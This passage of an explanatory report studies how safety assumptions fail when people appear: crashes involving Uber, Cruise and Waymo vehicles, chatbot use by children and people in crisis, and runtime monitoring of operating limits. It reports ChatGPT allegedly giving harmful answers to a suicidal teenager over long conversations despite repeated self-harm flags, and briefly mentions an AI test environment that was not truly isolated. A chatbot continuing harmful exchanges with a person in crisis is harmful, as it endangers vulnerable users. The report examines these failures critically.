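| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
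| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate her movement from a single position. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

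At 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car did not warn the operator during the pause. When the pause ended, the car could not avoid the woman within Uber's braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the speed of a collision. The car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

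The pause was not the only problem with the braking. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit in force, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, so removing the pause alone would have achieved little.

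The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software registered the emergency only slightly later, but then waited before responding.

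The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### Separating the omission from the other causes

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's software assigned likely goals to the road users it recognised, but it gave no goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a person's movement that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

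In one passage, the NTSB also attributes the wrong classifications to the missing crosswalk. Its later analysis treats them as a separate fault, which fits better with its description of the software. If the faults were separate, programming the software to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere would not have been enough to save her, because the software would have applied that rule only to something it had classified as a pedestrian. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped more, since they showed her moving across the road however the software classified her.

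Uber made both changes after the crash. In the company's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and get worse as the automation fails less often. Uber was therefore relying on operators, a weak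 safeguard, to cover a known kind of gap in its software.

Uber had good reason to know about jaywalkers. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to deal with them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The central strip beside the crash site had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs there prohibited crossing.

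Uber's limits on testing, known as the car's operational design domain, covered routes, speed, weather and road conditions, but did not exclude people crossing the street. The assumption that no vulnerable people would be present was in the software that predicted movement, so an assessor who read only the list of limits would not have found it.

Engineers can find an omission like this on paper by listing the people who use a street and checking how the software predicts each of them will behave. Driving tests may miss it if the testers work from the same incomplete list as the designers, and better sensors do not correct it. A recognition failure, by contrast, may affect only one encounter in thousands, so engineers need a large number of encounters to estimate the rate of missed detections.

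### The woman under the Cruise car

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the San Francisco collision in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In his account, a woman was crossing at a crosswalk against the signal on the evening of 2 October 2023. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board.

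Cruise's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. After the Nissan hit her, it classified her correctly only occasionally, and it eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

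The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. The software had misread the collision as a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked its lidar, a laser sensor, from detecting the woman so close to the bumper. An error about the car's position on the map also contributed. The car tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because a wheel was spinning against her legs and the software registered a fault. Otherwise it might have gone up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. She survived with serious injuries.

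Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or directly in front of it. Cruise's design depended on that assumption, which was especially likely to be false just after a collision. Koopman argues that the car should have located everyone nearby before moving, or waited for remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Waiting might have blocked a lane, and San Francisco officials had complained about stranded Cruise cars, but a short delay is acceptable when someone may be under the wheels. Even Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

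This could be called an omission or a recognition failure, depending on how precisely one describes the people the design covered. It covered pedestrians, and the software had recognised this one. But it did not properly handle a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" after a collision, according to a Cruise recall notice quoted in NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025). Cruise staff had called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that they had not planned for it and that the case is closer to Tempe than it first appears.

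### What Cruise told the authorities

More than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that staff played or tried to play a full video at these briefings but did not mention the dragging aloud because they assumed officials would ask about it. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

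California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first learned of the dragging from another agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, received the full video within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to the agency on 3 and 11 October and did not include it until 2 November. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The company showed reporters a shorter version that left out the dragging.

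Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, and Koopman recommends reading both investigations as the most favourable account Cruise could give. The delay also affected safety, because Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads until the state suspended its permits on 24 October. During those three weeks, other cars could have responded to a similar collision in the same way.

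Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November. NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision. It closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business.

### How Austin's schools found the Waymo problem

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side. A local television station broadcast a video of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason the agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

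The Atlanta case also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. Cameras on the buses record vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. By early December the district had found 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, and Education Week (2026) put the number at 23 by late January. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

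Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the first known event occurred on 22 September and that its own monitoring found it. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After it widely released a software update in mid-September, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

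The designers had provided for school buses, and the cars had usually recognised the bus and begun to stop. But a rule about keeping out of the way overrode the rule about waiting for children. A test that checked only whether the car could recognise a school bus would have missed this conflict.

The district's cameras were valuable because they did not depend on Waymo's software to detect its own mistakes, and they let the district check the company's assurances. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that on 20 November, three days after Waymo finished installing a correction, the district asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. It said that the new software already performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to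 software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Whether the recall worked

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, but the Austin cameras kept recording violations.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January in which an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The recall's fix could not have prevented this, because it did not address wrong answers from people. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the car did no worse than they did, but Waymo had promised that it would do better.

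In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

The recall therefore did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo corrected the faulty software only about two months after releasing it widely, so the period after the correction was much longer. Comparing the two periods would require knowing how often Waymo cars met stopped school buses in each. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only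 if somebody records and reports it.

The NTSB has been investigating the Austin incidents since January 2026. It can recommend changes but cannot impose them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened that investigation, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between that car and a large Chevrolet in front of it. In NHTSA's slightly different account, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries.

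The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when the child ran out. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Carscoops reports that the car had slowed to 6 mph by the time it hit the child, and that Waymo said the car had reacted faster than a human would have.

A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. The distance a car needs for braking depends on the square of its speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about as much road as slowing from 16 mph to a stop:

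17² − 6² = 253 ≈ 16²

With the same braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the child. The calculation assumes steady braking from the same point, so it is only approximate.

Waymo's claim about reaction time covers only the time after the child became visible. A careful driver outside a school at half past eight expects children to run out from between cars and slows down before seeing one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) therefore examines whether the car was cautious enough for the place and the time of day. The agency was still investigating when it opened the school bus inquiry in November.

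### What injury averages can show about children

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In December 2025 it claimed "twelve times fewer injury crashes", as quoted in Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. When the NTSB began its investigation, the company's safety chief said he was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, and pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)).

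If the twelvefold figure is right, it is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo cars would prevent many injuries overall. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of children near schools, even if it applies specifically to pedestrians. Suppose that human drivers injure 120 pedestrians over a certain distance, six of whom are children near schools, and that Waymo cars injure ten over the same distance. Those ten could include six children near schools. Waymo would then be twelve times safer on average and about 28 times safer for other pedestrians, but no safer for those children.

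The average does set an upper limit, because if Waymo cars injure ten people in this example, at most ten of them can be children. But ten is more than six, so the average cannot rule out that children near schools are worse off. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and only a small part of that would have been near schools when children were arriving or leaving.

Injury figures also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. If each illegal pass had a 12 per cent chance of injuring a child, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of no injuries in 23 passes. The real danger was probably far lower, because the cars could still detect pedestrians and brake while passing a bus. But 23 passes without an injury are too few to prove that.

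A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo cars pass illegally, compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. Waymo could track this share as a safety performance indicator, which companies use to check whether their safety claims still hold. The cameras on Austin's buses already record the illegal passes, but someone would also have to count the vehicles that stopped and waited.

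## Chatbots built for adults and used by children or people in crisis

Most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, and a few allow only adults. Yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Because chatbot companies mostly receive text, they have to guess users' ages or rely on users to state them.

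### What a date of birth proves

A company usually sets a minimum age in its terms and asks for a date of birth when someone signs up. It may also warn that the product is unsuitable for children. These measures depend on honesty, and a ten-year-old can enter 1990 as their birth year or pick up a tablet where a parent is already signed in. Common Sense Media (2026) points out that people can also use ChatGPT without signing up.

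A company that builds a chatbot for adults may test it on the questions adults ask and set its limits on sexual or violent content with adults in mind. The chatbot's safety then depends on the assumption that its users are adults.

OpenAI's terms allow teenagers to use ChatGPT from the age of 13 if a parent consents. A 16-year-old's safety therefore depends partly on whether a parent knows about the account, which OpenAI cannot tell from a date of birth.

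### How many children use chatbots

The October 2026 survey by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds, 55 per cent of 11-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. Reaching the usual minimum age of 13 made no visible difference to uptake, since the share rose by 19 points from age 9 to 11 and by 18 points from 11 to 13.

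The survey covered roughly 135 children at each age, so each of these figures could be off by about eight points either way. It also counted children who had tried a chatbot once, perhaps beside a parent. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI every week. Some services admit younger children with a parent's permission, so not all of these children were breaking a rule.

Claude is a better test of an adults-only rule, because Anthropic requires its users to be at least 18. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports a Pew Research Center survey of US teenagers in which 59 per cent had used ChatGPT, 9 per cent Character.AI and 3 per cent Claude. The United States has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so 3 per cent represents around 600,000 teenagers.

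*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that most children use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious.

### Adults who become vulnerable

Even a perfect age check at sign-up cannot identify an adult who is well in March and suicidal in June. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at the time at more than 800 million, which gives

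800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

or more than a million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, reviewed them with clinicians, and measured how often real conversations matched. Such conversations are so rare that small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add about 800,000 false cases a week. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, and called the estimates initial.

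The estimate also misses anyone who is suicidal but says nothing explicit about it. Because it covers a single week, it does not measure how many different people are affected over a year. It is also not evidence that ChatGPT caused users' distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis.

OpenAI also tested the chatbot on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of them, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The company had chosen difficult conversations, so this does not mean that 9 per cent of people in crisis get a bad answer. What counts as a good answer is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated responses on mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

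### What OpenAI's systems recorded about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly for homework the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that the company's systems had recorded both his age and the danger he was in.

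According to the Raines, ChatGPT's memory feature had stored that their son was 16. OpenAI's moderation software, which scored every message, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 in April. The Raines allege that the software never stopped a conversation.

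If the scores were true probabilities, the 181 strongest flags would include at least

23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5 ≈ 100

genuine ones. Moderation scores are not exactly probabilities, but even a much lower number would have been alarming. One message might be a song lyric or a dark joke. Dozens of likely warnings from one account are very hard to explain that way. As with the Israeli troops in Shejaiya, the failure seems to have been in judging each sign separately. The last image he uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk, although it came after months of flagged messages.

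The Raines also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used. They infer from a later company document that OpenAI had tested it almost entirely with single questions. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in those tests but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in longer exchanges. If they are right, OpenAI had not shown the model to be safe for a user who sent hundreds of messages a day, whether a child or an adult.

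On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, in a passage the Raines quote from its *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI added that its software had sometimes failed to block content because the software underestimated how serious the content was.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In its court response, it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). PolitiFact reports that OpenAI also said he had risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts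 under seal.

The 100 referrals could help OpenAI because they suggest that its safeguards often worked, but they also make it harder to argue that the danger was undetectable. The referrals do not show whether the conversations as a whole were safe, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give a harmful answer in the next.

Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. That argument may carry weight in court, but the terms are a very weak safety measure, because people in crisis do not stop using a product when its terms forbid them to discuss the crisis. Adam's age, stored in ChatGPT's memory, was also a reason to check whether a parent had consented. Whether this counts as OpenAI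 knowing his age is a harder question, since it is possible that no employee saw it.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among the ChatGPT lawsuits covered by a petition to handle them together. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, reports that the suits are now centralised in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

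State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing a statement on the company's page about parental controls. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), these states accuse the company of misleading parents about safety, partly through the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also allege that it collected children's data without properly checking whether users were children. Private plaintiffs filed more suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

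Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, faced similar claims earlier. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her allegation that his long and intimate exchanges with its chatbots had led to his death. The company denied the allegations. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage. The parties later settled, so no trial established what the company had known.

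### What the companies changed

In November 2025 Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, as Michael Robb of Common Sense Media notes. The ban removes the main danger for teenagers who give their real age, but it protects a 15-year-old who claims to be 25 only if the company detects the false age. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company will keep operating while it looks for a buyer.

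OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to their teenager's and be notified if the software detects a possible crisis. This helps only if the parent knows about the account and the teenager keeps using it. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told the US Senate that a Washington Post columnist had got around the controls within minutes (Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*).

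Other changes apply to adults too. OpenAI began sending some conversations that show acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if they seemed to need support. The company has also tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT respond to danger that emerges gradually, which it calls "a difficult, long-term challenge".

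### Laws that depend on what a company knows

The main US federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company whose service is aimed at a general audience has this duty only if it actually knows that the user is under 13, so a company that avoids finding out can have fewer duties than one that checks.

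California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are those that can meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. But it must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts from users of any age.

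New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. Both duties apply to all users, so an operator cannot avoid them by claiming that it thought a user was an adult.

### How age prediction works

In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. The software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers. An adult restricted by mistake can have the restrictions lifted by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

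None of these signals measures age directly. A student who asks about algebra at four in the afternoon may be 15, but an adult at evening school may ask the same questions. A child using a parent's account inherits years of an adult's history. The software is probably most accurate for people far from the age limit and least accurate for 17- and 18-year-olds, who behave much alike.

OpenAI's January announcement gave no error rates. Published figures are easier to find for software that estimates age from a face, the method used in selfie checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and on visa photographs the best was wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not to reliably tell whether someone who looks 18 is an adult.

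Even a fairly accurate age classifier makes many mistakes in a large population. Suppose a service has 1 million users, 10 per cent of them minors, and its classifier correctly identifies 90 per cent of the minors and 95 per cent of the adults.

| | Placed with minors | Placed with adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The software misses 10,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults, so a third of restricted users are adults. The share of minors in the adult version falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and at that scale the same rates would mean about 9 million missed minors.

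The company can set the software to flag more users as minors. If it then catches 99 per cent of minors but clears only 80 per cent of adults, it misses 1,000 minors and restricts 180,000 adults. The change protects 9,000 more minors but restricts 135,000 more adults, at least until they prove their age. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the restrictions are. Losing sexual role-play for a day is a minor nuisance, but losing frank medical information could be harmful.

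### Identity checks, prediction or protection for everyone

The Raines want OpenAI to verify every user's age, require parental consent for minors and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

| Approach | Children it may miss | Adults in crisis | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for all | Those using an adult's account or documents | No protection | Sensitive records, exclusion of people without documents |
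| Age prediction | Those whose use resembles an adult's | No protection | Analysis of behaviour, adults wrongly restricted |
| Safeguards for everyone | None because of age | Protected if the safeguards work | Less freedom for adults |

Identity checks are the hardest to fool, but they create records that attackers want to steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a contractor's system and might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, submitted mainly to appeal decisions about their age. A check also links a name to conversations that many people have only because they feel anonymous, so some adults would stop asking about an abusive partner or an addiction. According to the Raines, ChatGPT already had their son's correct age, so verifying it would have helped only if OpenAI had then acted on it.

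Safeguards that apply to every user do not depend on knowing who is present. A chatbot that refuses to help anyone plan a suicide protects adults in crisis as well as the 10,000 minors whom the classifier missed. It will also sometimes refuse a novelist or a nurse with a legitimate question. That drawback is small when the instructions could help someone die within hours, so the strictest rule for such instructions should apply to everyone.

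It is less clear that ending the conversation helps. It stops the chatbot from doing further harm, but it may leave a person alone at a dangerous moment, and some people will open another chatbot. It seems better for the chatbot to refuse the dangerous request, stay in the conversation and offer a way to reach human help, provided that it still refuses after several hundred messages.

The case for age limits is stronger for content that is harmless to most adults but risky for children, such as sexual role-play or simulated romance. Banning it for everyone would greatly restrict adults' freedom to protect a minority of users. Predicting users' ages with software is a reasonable first check. Only adults who want the restricted features and whom the software cannot identify as adults would then need to prove their age. The company would hold far fewer identity documents, and adults who preferred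 not to show one could still use the rest of the service.

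## Methods for checking that a system is still in its intended environment

People can get past a locked door or a minimum age in a chatbot's terms, so someone has to keep checking whether they are still absent while the system runs. Engineers do this well for conditions that a sensor measures directly, such as altitude or speed. Checking for people is harder because a search can miss someone who is there.

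### Turning an assumption into a check

No camera can check the statement "the hall is empty at night", because it leaves open which part of the hall, which hours and what counts as empty. For a warehouse robot that cannot recognise people, the operator might replace it with something like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurable statement | No person within 4 metres of the robot between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. |
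| Owner | The night manager, who plans the shifts and can switch the robot off |
| Data source | Two heat cameras and the record of door openings |
| Threshold | Software at least 20 per cent confident that it sees a person |
| Expiry | Half a second for a camera image, 12 minutes for a search on foot |
| Safe response | Robot stops, and the owner searches the hall before restarting it |

The owner has to be someone who hears about changes. An engineer at the robot's maker would be a poor choice, because the warehouse could add a night shift without telling him. The operator also has to choose the response in advance, since the night staff may not know whether stopping is safe.

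Claims that a system is isolated also need to be checked. In one 2026 AI test, a supposedly sealed environment turned out not to be isolated from a real company.

### A drone that looks for people on a landing pad

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried out most of these steps in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing pad. Software on board searched the camera images for people, represented by mannequins, because the taxi must not land on anyone.

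The software could find people reliably only in images similar to those it had learned from. A person covers too few pixels if the drone flies too high, and the image may blur if it flies too fast. The researchers therefore limited the software's operational design domain to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of at most 10 degrees, inside a virtual boundary around the airfield. One runtime monitor compared the drone's sensor readings with these limits. Another measured the brightness, colour, contrast and number of edges in each image. If either monitor found a problem, a "safety switch" treated the software's results as untrustworthy.

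The researchers labelled 587 images by hand to check the software's results. It had found 51 per cent of the mannequins over all flights, but 87 per cent of those in images taken within the limits, where false detections were much rarer. The difference is so large partly because the researchers broke the limits on purpose, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. On a normal flight the monitor would have less to filter out.

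The monitor could only warn the pilot when the software's report of an empty pad was unreliable. It did not find any of the mannequins that the software had missed. Even within the limits, the software missed 13 per cent of the mannequins. The researchers point out that a drone can hover for a few seconds and look several times, which would help if the software is likely to detect a mannequin in the next image after missing it in one.

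### From a written domain to a running monitor

Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, explain how to produce a monitor like this from a formal description of the domain:

1. An expert arranges the conditions in a tree, with branches for weather, light, landing pads, other aircraft and so on, and gives each one a permitted range.
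2. A tool exports the tree as a text file that people and computers can both read. For altitude, the file contains limits of 20 and 50 metres and warning levels of 25 and 45.
3. A program translates every limit into a rule in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The rule triggers an alarm when a value crosses the limit.
4. Someone matches each name in the tree with the corresponding name in the drone's records.

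People still have to do the matching by hand, and mistakes are easy to make. The tree gave altitude in metres above the ground, but the drone recorded it in millimetres above sea level. At an airfield 180 metres above sea level, a drone flying at a permitted 40 metres would record 220,000. If nobody converted the values, the monitor would sound an alarm on every flight. An error in the other direction could stop the monitor from ever sounding an alarm, which is worse because nobody would notice.

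Some conditions have no sensor. The researchers mention cobblestones, which a designer can easily write into a domain but a vehicle may not be able to tell from concrete. One solution is to define the condition by things sensors can measure, such as droplet size and rainfall for "light rain". A designer could similarly define "person present" by heat and movement, but no such definition would work reliably for "civilian" or "adult". The researchers conclude that if nobody can determine whether a condition holds, or the sensor fails, the operator cannot safely use the software that depends on that condition.

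### What it means to look and find nobody

Suppose there is a chance *p* that someone is in the hall, and each look finds a person who is there with chance *d*. The chance that someone is there and *n* independent looks all miss them is p(1−d)^n. The chance that the hall is empty is 1−p. Once the search has found nobody, only these two possibilities remain, so the chance that someone is there is

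p(1−d)^n / [p(1−d)^n + 1−p]

With a 20 per cent chance of presence at the start, and three looks that each find half of the people present, this gives

0.2 × 0.5³ / (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. But if the person is sitting behind a shelf that blocks the camera every time, looking again adds nothing. If all three looks share one blind spot and count as a single look, the remaining chance is

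0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent.

Real searches usually fall in between. If one person in ten would be in a place the camera can never see, even a thousand looks would leave about a 2.4 per cent chance that someone is there. To get below that, the operator needs another kind of check, such as counting people in and out at the door.

The result also depends on *p*, the searcher's estimate, before searching, of the probability that someone is in the hall. If the searcher is already certain that the hall is empty, *p* is zero, and the formula gives zero however poor the search was. The value of *d* has to come from tests with people or dummies in known places, because tests in an empty hall can't measure how often the camera misses someone.

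### How quickly a search goes out of date

Now suppose that people arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 per hour and that none leave. The chance that nobody arrives in *t* hours is e^(−0.1t), so after ten hours the chance that someone is present is

1 − 0.97 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.64

The 3 per cent has become 64 per cent.

An operator can use the same formula to set an expiry time for a search result. If the safety case allows at most a 5 per cent chance that someone is present, the result remains valid for about 12 minutes. If people arrived half as often, it would remain valid for about 25 minutes. The search with the shared blind spot left an 11 per cent chance, so its result would exceed the limit even when the search had just ended.

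People tend to arrive in bunches, so an expiry time based on the average arrival rate for the whole night will be too long at the change of shift.

### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the chance of it in each trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. This rule of three comes from asking how likely an event could be and still have a 5 per cent chance of never occurring. For an event with a small chance *q* per trial,

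(1−q)^n = 0.05, so nq ≈ 3

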